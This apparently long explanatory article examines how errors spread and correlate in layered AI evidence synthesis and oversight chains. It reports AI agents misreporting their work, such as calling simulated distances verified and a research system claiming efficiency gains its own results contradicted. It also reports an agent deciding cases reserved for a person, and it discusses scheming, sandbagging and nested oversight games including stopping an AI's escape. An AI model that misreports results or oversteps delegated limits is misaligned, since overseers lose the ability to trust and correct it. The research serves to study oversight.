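In AI systems made of several agents, an agent may believe what another wrote and build on it. An error can therefore spread even when right answers outnumber wrong ones, unlike in a majority vote. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured this spread by planting a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counting how many others adopted it. When agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next, and the share of agents holding it rose in steps. In the model behind the experiment, an agent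 is more likely to accept the error after hearing it from several other agents. If each exposure had a 20 percent chance of persuading the agent, three exposures would have a 49 percent chance.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four arrangements of several agents, on six sets of tasks and with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reports that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents did because of failures in coordination, not how many more mistakes they made. The agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

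| Arrangement | Extra-work factor | Success at financial analysis, relative to one agent | Success at planning in Minecraft, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 17.2 | +57% | −70% |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | +75% | −42% |
| A coordinator plus some debate | 5.1 | +73% | −39% |
| A coordinator | 4.4 | +81% | −50% |

When Kim and colleagues controlled for the systems' other properties, the extra-work factor did not significantly predict success. The kind of task mattered more. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can research separately, much as the 1,000 reports do. In the planning tasks, each step depends on the one before, and every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent. The independent agents are also a poor stand-in for the bottom level of a tree, because the system joined their outputs without voting on or comparing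 them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well voting corrects errors. It does suggest that skipping the comparison is a mistake, since the independent agents did worst on both tasks in the table.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined where errors began in 95 failed runs from public collections, most of them attempts to answer research questions. Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In 88 of the runs, all from one collection, this fault typically appeared 18 percent of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67 percent of the run later. The most common faults were bad decisions made with adequate information (42 percent) and invented facts or results (26 percent).

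In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

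That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the sample contains only failures and Claude was told to look for faults that survived to the end, which excluded any error the agents repaired. The agents did fix some errors, which is the main reason Claude placed the fatal fault later than human labellers had in 11 runs. The researchers checked those 11 cases by hand but left a wider human check of Claude's records for later. In the runs that had a human label, Claude's choice fell within one step of it 59 percent of the time.

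An evidence hierarchy is still vulnerable to early faults like these. The next node weighs a wrong verdict from the bottom level against nine others, which is a stronger check than most of these agents' false beliefs were given. But a false statement in the question or the shared instructions goes unchallenged, because every node starts from it. When a node finds a contradiction, the system has to correct the faulty verdict below as well as rerun the node's own round, or the next round will begin with the same mistake.

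### Chains of overseers

"Recursive oversight" can also refer to a chain in which each level is a more capable AI, rather than to a tree of evidence. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger AI becomes trusted and supervises the next. No vote corrects a mistake, so if any overseer fails, every later step relies on an AI that nobody should have trusted. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

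Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate those chances with Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a particular task is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into smaller steps makes each contest easier, but the overseer at every step must win. If overseer and opponent improve at the same rate and the task favours neither side, two steps of 200 points succeed 24 percent of the time each but only 6 percent together, which is worse than a single step. Now suppose the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage and the total gap is 800 points. One step again succeeds 9 percent of the time, but four steps of 200 succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 33 percent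 together. With eight steps, the total falls to 27 percent. A chain therefore helps only if the task favours the overseer, and even then only up to a certain length.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and related the models' results to a general rating of ability. They calculated the best chain of overseers for each game when the final system is rated 400 points above the first overseer.

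| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

All four figures fall further when the final system is stronger. They are rough because the games are simplified, the general rating comes from people's preferences between chatbots, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, 51.7 percent for the most favourable game is far from the failure rates that regulators accept for aircraft or nuclear reactors, which Engels and colleagues use for comparison.

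A third arrangement keeps the question the same and adds critics. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a critic reads two answers to a question and judges them. A second-level critic reads two such critiques along with the answers, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques. The premise is that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as judging an answer is easier than finding it.

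When people filled every role, accuracy on 64 school mathematics questions rose from 66.3 percent for the first answers to 82.5, 90.6 and 93.8 percent at the three levels of criticism. The last increase amounts to two questions. A third-level judgement takes about as much work as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven people who answered independently was right 85.9 percent of the time. Criticism therefore beat voting by about 8 points, compared with 27 points over the first answers. On an English reading test, it beat voting by about 10 points.

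The results were less regular when AI systems wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and people gave the final judgement on questions that were hard for them.

| Questions and AI system | Person alone | AI alone | Person as first-level critic | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
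| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who read the AI's answers did better than people without the AI or the AI alone. But most of the gain came at the first level, and accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four cases.

When AI systems played every role, extra levels added little, and the detailed results for two small models show why. If both inputs to a first-level critic were right, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98.4 percent of the time. If both were wrong, it did so 1.1 percent of the time. If they disagreed, it was right 55.5 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A critic that accepts any agreement and tosses a coin otherwise has an error rate of

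e² + ½ × 2e(1 − e) = e,

so its level changes nothing. With Qwen's actual figures, and inputs that are independently wrong 30 percent of the time, the output is wrong 28 percent of the time. Both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger critic could work the problem out afresh, as the human critics evidently did. In an evidence hierarchy, that would mean going back to the reports when two verdicts disagree, and sometimes when they agree.

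## Errors that the evidence and its judges share

Suppose the 30 laboratory studies that used the faulty blood-test kit fill three clusters of ten. If nobody notices the kit, the next level receives three confident "yes" answers that all depend on that kit. The studies' errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because they share a cause. The AI systems that judge the clusters can also make correlated errors, for example because they learned from the same text. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods cannot deal with either problem.

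### Why the findings are hard to combine

Their subject is AI safety research. A developer wants to know whether its next AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. AI agents do much of the research, and the developer combines the results into one probability that the system is not scheming. The case against relying on that number has six premises:

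1. Nobody can measure the answer directly, because that would mean deploying the system where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happened. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on other models.
2. It is uncertain what each study implies about the new system, so each one contributes a probability.
3. These uncertainties are correlated.
4. The right overall probability depends on the correlations as well as on the individual results. Someone who misjudges the correlations can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if every study is sound.
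5. The correlations are hard to discover and can change suddenly.
6. Existing protocols put subtasks back together in a simple way. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, which has no place for correlated probabilities.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the third and fourth premises with ten papers that each give evidence that the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely, but they may all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they share a theory that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all ten would be undermined if it were, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5 percent.

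Correlated errors can come from three sources. The first is the AI agents, which share weights and training data and may inherit the same biases from the model that rewarded them in training. For example, a shared tendency to do poor work on safety research without saying so could weaken many studies at once. The second is human reviewers, who also have biases in common, and the third is the research projects themselves, which share assumptions, methods and concepts.

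Some correlations are easy to spot, such as one between two papers that use the same technique. Others appear only among three or more papers. A change in the world can also create a new correlation. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time.

The sixth premise needs qualifying. In prover-estimator debate, which Irving helped develop before he co-wrote this argument, the estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims at a node. It can therefore represent ten papers as all right or all wrong together. A stable argument also tolerates errors whether or not they coincide, but this protection weakens with depth. With ρ = 4, sub-claims that are each wrong at most 1 percent of the time can make one node wrong up to 4 percent of the time, and a three-level tree wrong up to 64 percent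 of the time. The estimator's probabilities at one node also do not cover papers under another node.

Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, because much of this research resembles normal science, which people have evaluated fairly well in the past. Bowkis and colleagues attribute much of that success to later correction. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Correction is easier in the treatment example, because doctors can keep watching patients after a decision.

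### What 1,000 correlated reports are worth

Suppose each report estimates the benefit of the treatment with an error of variance *V*, and any two errors have correlation *r*. Each error then behaves as if it had two parts, one that all the reports share, with variance *rV*, and one of its own, with variance (1 − r)V. Averaging *n* reports shrinks the second part and leaves the first as it was, so the variance of the average is

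rV + (1 − r)V/n = V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

An average of *m* independent reports would have a variance of V/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. The table gives it for several correlations, the last from a measurement on language models described below.

| Reports | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
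| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.9 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 reports are worth about ten independent ones. Another 99,000 would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Someone who treats the 1,000 reports as independent will state a margin of error about ten times too small. The judge with time to read ten reports would learn about as much from ten independent ones as from all 1,000, but ten picked from the 1,000 are worth only about five independent reports.

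Correlated errors can make a conclusion more reliable. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, compares two cases in which each of two beliefs is wrong 20 percent of the time. If the team fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with fully shared ones. If one wrong belief is enough for failure, it fails 36 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with fully shared ones. Shared errors therefore make votes less reliable, because a vote relies on some results to make up for errors in others, but they help conclusions that need every result to be right. The 9.6 percent risk calculated earlier for ten results that must all be right falls to 1 percent if they always fail together.

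### Bias that averaging leaves in place

The formula assumes that shared errors could go either way. Often their direction is fixed, as when a blood test always reads too high. If every report overstates the benefit by *b*, each estimate is

true benefit + b + the report's own error,

and so is the average, except that the reports' own errors have nearly disappeared. Suppose the treatment really shortens the illness by half a day, every report adds one day, and the reports' own errors have a standard deviation of three days. The average of 1,000 reports will be close to 1.5 days, with a standard error of about 0.1. Adding more reports makes this wrong answer more precise. Dividing them into equal clusters makes no difference either, because an average of averages is the same as the overall average.

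Taking a majority vote of the reports does not correct the bias. Suppose a report counts as a yes if it finds a benefit of at least one day. Without the bias, about 43 percent of the reports would count as a yes, and the treatment would lose the vote. The bias raises that share to about 57 percent, which makes a majority for the treatment almost certain among 1,000 reports.

The nodes can add a bias of their own. If each level shifts the result by δ in the same direction, the conclusion after *d* levels is off by

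b + dδ.

If every node overstates the benefit by a tenth of a day, a tree with three levels overstates it by 0.3 days. If the nodes instead made random errors of that size, averaging would remove most of the errors from the lower levels, and the typical error at the top would be only 0.11 days, nearly all of it from the final node. Random errors therefore matter most near the top, while a bias matters equally at every level. Many models tend to broaden conclusions when they summarise, which is a bias of this kind. If each level inflated the benefit by 10 percent, three levels would inflate it by 33 percent.

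A million reports in clusters of ten need six levels, which would double the drift to 0.6 days. Clusters of 100 would need only three levels, but δ might be larger because each node would condense more. A designer can estimate δ by running the tree on invented reports with a known average, but this test reveals only the biases that those reports trigger.

### Groups that fail together

The effective sample size depends on correlations between pairs, but pairs do not always reveal how a group behaves. The four-sided die showed this for the truth of claims, and the same is true of errors. Suppose three judges each answer 16 questions and get four wrong. Any two of them are wrong together on exactly one question, which is what independence would predict, so every pairwise correlation is zero. At least two patterns fit this description:

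| Judges who are wrong | Questions in the first pattern | Questions in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| One | 9 | 6 |
| Two | 0 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

In the first pattern, the majority vote is wrong on one question, but the judges are unanimous on it, so the next level gets no warning. In the second, the vote is wrong on three questions, and one judge dissents on each. No test that compares the judges two at a time can distinguish the two patterns.

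Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and looks for the effect in real models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. No vote among the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong, so voting could achieve at most 94.8 percent accuracy.

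Seventeen is a small number of problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. An error in the answer key would also look like a mistake by all 67 models. The danger is greatest when the models agree on the same wrong answer, but on an open-ended problem they can fail in different ways, and a judge who sees them disagree at least has a warning.

### How alike language models err

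Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and compared pairs of models only on questions both had got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

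Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison because question writers include tempting wrong answers, which people choose too. But Kim and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even after accounting for company and size. More accurate models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, comparing each with others of similar ability from different developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

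similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree 82 percent of the time if their errors are independent. If they agree 91 percent of the time instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option.

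Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. In a hierarchy, a node may therefore accept a faulty verdict from the node below if it would have made the same error.

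In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective sample size of a panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

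This experiment treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But when Kohli kept only the 179 pairs on which at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine votes were still worth only 2.7 votes. Across three sets of questions, panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favours the people, since their majority determined the right answers.

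Models may also take the same side on questions that have no agreed answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam and split two against one on a few contested answers. Of 26 language models, 22 leaned towards the two examiners and only one came close to the third. A panel of models would probably have reported a clear result where experts were divided. In the treatment tree, a dispute over how to count patients who dropped out could likewise go unreported at every node.

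### Trusting AI-made evidence less

One commenter on the argument of Bowkis and colleagues expected a different harm, mainly lost productivity. The commenter argued that people who delegate work already allow for the chance that it is poor. Knowing that some AI-produced research is bad, but not which, they would change their minds less than if they had done the work themselves. Millions of AI-written papers might then influence them only as much as thousands of human-written ones, and decision-makers would stay close to their earlier beliefs. The commenter accepted that confirmation bias could still make people overconfident.

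Discounting would prevent overconfidence only if readers discounted a large body of evidence more heavily than a small one. Suppose a reader counts each report as a hundredth of an independent one. This is right for 1,000 reports with a correlation of 0.1, which are worth about ten independent reports. But the same reader would count 100,000 such reports as 1,000, when they are still worth about ten. Discounting also reduces how far a reader moves without changing the direction, so if the blood test is faulty, the reader still moves towards the wrong answer.

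### Belief networks

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain claim and each arrow shows that one claim affects how likely another is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that these networks could help, because Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed using them in safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe.

Suppose the treatment has an even chance of working and ten reports use the same kit. If the kit is sound, each report favours the treatment with a probability of 80 percent if it works and 20 percent if it doesn't. If the kit is faulty, every report favours the treatment regardless, and there is a 10 percent chance of this. The network has arrows from "the treatment works" and "the kit is sound" to each report. It gives these results when all the reports are favourable:

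| Favourable reports, with none unfavourable | Chance that the treatment works, ignoring the kit | Chance according to the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 66% |

Ten favourable reports are weaker evidence than three, because agreement among all ten suggests the kit is faulty. Eight favourable and two unfavourable reports would raise the chance to over 99.9 percent, since a faulty kit could not have produced the two unfavourable ones. A majority vote would treat ten out of ten as the better result.

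The network also needs only six probabilities here, whereas a list of every combination of ten yes-or-no reports would need 1,023. But its answer depends heavily on the chance of a faulty kit, which someone has to guess. If that chance is 1 percent instead of 10, ten favourable reports make it 92 percent likely that the treatment works.

The larger problem is a shared cause that nobody has thought to include. Before the financial crisis of 2008, analysts priced bundles of mortgages with correlations estimated from years when house prices had only risen. The mathematics was sound for those years but failed when prices fell across the country. In a debate, an opponent could attack a network by naming a cause that it leaves out, such as a statistical program that 200 trials used, but only if the opponent did not have the same blind spot.

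### Varied models and judges

If copies of one model share errors, an obvious remedy is to use different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. They had 15 models judge the same claims and measured false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the rate of false agreement is

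pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the increase due to correlation. Suppose both models accept 20 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2 percent.

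Gorbett and colleagues got most of their results with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it represents a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models were open-weight, and most of the questions were easy compared with weighing a trial. Still, a designer should probably prioritize the accuracy of judges over their variety.

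Kohli also found that models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families. The pair with the highest correlation was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with the best model from each family was worth 1.9 independent votes, and giving more weight to accurate judges recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall from independent voting. Chen found that combining models helps most when they fail on different questions, which cannot be determined from company names. A designer would therefore have to test candidates on clusters with known answers and choose judges whose mistakes do not coincide.

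A judge built differently may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language model for marking work against set criteria. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, while the researchers had expected about 121. People may add more variety, and Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better. Such panels would take up the human time that the hierarchy is meant to save.

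Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without an answer key. The designer turns each question into two opposite claims, such as "the trial recorded more than ten deaths" and "the trial recorded ten deaths or fewer", and asks each model about them separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and two models that each accept both share an error. In an example from the paper, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. The check finds the 6 pairs in which they also accept the true claim. It can't detect the other 4, because both models reject the true claim and their answers are as consistent as correct ones. The check therefore finds fewer of the models' shared errors when the models are more consistent.

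None of these measures corrects a fault in the reports themselves. Even nine perfectly independent judges who read the laboratory studies will all accurately repeat the findings, including the errors caused by faulty blood tests.

### Clusters with a shared assumption

Grouping reports that share an assumption, as in the laboratory clusters, lets a node treat dependent reports as little more than one finding. Suppose the 1,000 reports form 100 such clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 within each cluster and none between clusters. Each cluster is then worth 1.1 independent reports, and the whole collection about 110. Dividing the reports this way gives the next level 100 nearly independent verdicts to combine, though it adds no information.

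Real reports are rarely this easy to group, because each one rests on several assumptions. Ten blood-test kits, ten statistical methods and ten patient registers make 1,000 combinations, and every report could use a different one. Grouping the reports by kit then separates those that share a register. The designer must also know which assumptions matter.

### A few new studies in place of the corpus

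The correlations would be simpler if the conclusion depended on fewer findings. An AI agent could choose the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this replaces the problem of combining evidence with the problem of trusting the agent's choice.

They propose an alternative called compactification. An AI agent would periodically produce a few completely new pieces of research, designed to capture as much as possible of what the existing research had found. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, and developers could train the first agent to raise that score. Human reviewers would then have perhaps ten studies to check instead of 1,000.

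This proposal has not been tested in an experiment. Its score measures how well the new studies predict what the old ones concluded, not whether those conclusions were true. If all 1,000 reports overstate the benefit by a day, the new studies score best when they lead the second agent to expect the same overstatement. One large trial with a sound blood test might reveal the real benefit of half a day, but it would predict the old reports badly and score low. To reward such a trial, the developer would need some results without the old reports' fault and would have to know which ones those were.

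## Tracing a conclusion back to its sources

A judge who doubts that the treatment works needs to be able to trace that conclusion back to the reports. Provenance is the record that links a statement higher up the tree to the evidence it came from. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a technical standard for data on the web, uses the word more broadly to cover the things, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, so that others can assess whether to trust it.

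### What each node should record

A log of everything the system did is not enough to trace a conclusion back to its sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system, The AI Scientist, that tried to train neural networks more efficiently without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time, yet the system's paper reported better efficiency. The logs recorded which code had run and what came out, but not why the system counted this as a success, and outside evaluators spent hours working that out.

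The next table shows what a node in the treatment tree could record, using the earlier cluster in which one trial of older patients found strokes.

| Entry | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The ten reports, by name and version | Whether a report is missing or appears twice |
| Source passages | The table row with 12 strokes in 200 treated patients and 3 in 200 untreated ones | Whether the report contains those figures, and for which patients |
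| Verdict | 75 percent likely to work, with two sentences of reasons | Whether the verdict follows from the inputs |
| Dissent | One trial found harm, and one of three judges voted no | Whether a higher node dropped the disagreement |
| Exclusions | "Report 7 left out: same patients as report 3" | Whether the reason is good, and whether it applies to other reports too |

Rasheed and colleagues would also label every link with its meaning, such as "supports" or "contradicts". A search by similar wording finds reports both for and against a claim, so an unlabeled link doesn't show which side a report is on. The reasons for excluding a report are especially easy to lose, because nothing in the final text points to the reports that the system left out.

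The record can be wrong. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) audited two literature reviews that their own system of AI agents had produced. In one, four files gave four different totals for the included studies: 114, 117, 123 and 125. A reviewer agent from the same family of models noticed none of these discrepancies. One file also recorded the outline as approved, while the outline file still listed it as awaiting approval. In the other review, the coordinating agent decided 72 borderline cases that the design reserved for a person. But that review's totals agreed, because the system recalculated them from its log of decisions at every step. A program should therefore compile as much of the record as possible.

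### Traceable but wrong

A reader may trace a claim to its source and find that the source does not support it. Rasheed and colleagues therefore measure both the share of claims that a reader can trace and the share of citations that support their claims. They also propose measuring how many conflicts between sources the system reports and how many minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies, is the most developed practical case of layered synthesis. An automated system searches for studies, extracts their numbers and judges how much each study's design may have biased its results. It then pools the numbers, rates the certainty of the pooled result and writes a report. Each stage builds on the output of earlier ones, much like the levels of an evidence hierarchy.

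*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that labels each result with its study, comparison, patients, outcome, time point and type of analysis, and links extracted numbers to passages that a program can look up. The links worked for 95.7 percent of the numbers, but a link can work even if the passage does not support the judgement. In one experiment, the researchers had the language model apply the formal rules for risk of bias, which a program normally applied. The system then found slightly more of the passages that human annotators had chosen as evidence (52.8 percent, compared with 50.9), but it got only 6 of 32 overall judgements right, compared with 20 when the program applied the rules.

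A number can also be correct and traceable but used in the wrong place. The SELECT2 trial compared two approaches to treating large strokes, and its report gave both deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days.

| Outcome | Clot removal and standard care | Standard care only |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 44 of 174 (25.3%) |
| Deaths within 90 days | 68 of 177 (38.4%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |

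The review needed deaths within 90 days. OpenHands CLI, a general-purpose AI agent, entered deaths in hospital instead, and its final report listed them under the 90-day heading. Anyone who looked up those numbers would have found them in the trial's report. The relative difference between the groups is about 7 percent for both measures, but the mistake cut the absolute difference from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

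Other errors also spread to later steps. For one trial, the automated review system meta-pipe reported that 58 patients had died or needed constant care, when the right number was 36. The wrong number was carried into its statistics and the material for its report. Codex CLI, another general-purpose agent, extracted one outcome from only one of six studies. As a result, the other five were not assessed for bias, and there was too little data to pool.

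Xie, Li and colleagues scored all four systems on 2,133 facts from seven published reviews. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's reported facts that were right with the share of expected facts it got right.

| Stage | MetaRigor | Codex CLI | OpenHands CLI | meta-pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting numbers | 86.9 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 |
| Judging risk of bias | 63.7 | 56.5 | 20.3 | 34.3 |
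| Rating certainty | 64.0 | 40.2 | 41.8 | 63.2 |
| Writing the report | 92.4 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 73.9 |
| All stages | 77.0 | 67.2 | 51.8 | 48.3 |

MetaRigor was weakest at judging bias and certainty. A stronger model may help. In tests of single stages, switching from a DeepSeek model to GPT-6.1 Terra raised MetaRigor's accuracy on overall risk of bias from 62.5 to 84.4 percent, but lowered the share of results it extracted completely and correctly from 87.2 to 68.7 percent. The seven-review comparison also began after the search for studies, so it did not test whether a system misses relevant studies.

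### Where the errors enter

Search was the main problem for Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) in *AutoSynthesis*. They asked their system whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, and compared its answer with a published meta-analysis by human researchers. The human team found a pooled effect of 0.020 on a standard scale, which was not statistically significant, while AutoSynthesis found a significant effect of 0.143. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the results similar because the gap is within a tolerance of 0.20 used in earlier reanalyses. But a reader who wants to know whether there is any effect would get a different answer from each analysis.

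AutoSynthesis included five of the seven studies in the human review. Its search missed one, and it could not obtain the full text of the other. It also added three studies, including one that was off topic and one that appeared after the human team's search ended. A reader can reconstruct much of this because the system logs its reasons for excluding studies. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the largest discrepancies to search and access, but extraction may also have contributed. On the seven effects that the two reviews shared, the system's figures correlated with the human team's at only 0.69.

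In a larger test, AI systems lost relevant articles mostly after the search. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built the *MetaSyn* benchmark from 422 published meta-analyses and tested AI systems on 86 of them. The top 200 results of the best search included 91.7 percent of the articles that the human reviewers had used, but the systems' final lists contained at most 51.2 percent. To test whether a better search would help, the researchers put all the right articles at the top of the results. GPT-5.4 still listed only 48.6 percent of them, and it listed 48.0 percent when it received only those articles.

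This is partly because systems that worked from a fixed set of results listed too few articles. They averaged 10 to 13 when the right number averaged 19.5, although nothing limited the length. But a system that decided on each article separately also rejected about half of the right articles it had found, though readers can see in its log where it lost them. Across all the systems, the reports matched the published review's overall direction (positive, negative or mixed) only 51 to 62 percent of the time.

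*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tested only extraction, using GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 studies from five fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.70 for extracting a study's sample size and 0.26 for pairing each supposed cause with its outcome. They scored 0.00 for complete records, which also included the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size. That zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's own error analysis, in which the models recovered 45 percent of such records from papers with few results.

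The models usually identified the right elements but connected them wrongly. In 15.5 percent of the wrong pairs, they swapped cause and outcome. Small errors grew when the models combined results. They correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants only 20 percent of the time, although they scored 0.66 on the extraction behind those counts. Both models did better overall when they read one paper at a time than when they received all the papers in a field together, which is a reason to use small clusters at the bottom of a tree. MetaRigor's much higher extraction scores probably reflect an easier task, since the results to look for were specified in advance.

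These studies attribute errors to different stages partly because they tested different stages. A complete system could have all of these problems. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, calculate that if ten stages are each right 95 percent of the time, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). They consider this far too pessimistic, since people correct some errors, many errors do not cause others, and ordinary statistical code does not make the kinds of mistakes a language model makes.

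### Auditing nodes at random

With a complete record, an auditor can pick nodes at random and check each verdict against its inputs. If a share *p* of the nodes is wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

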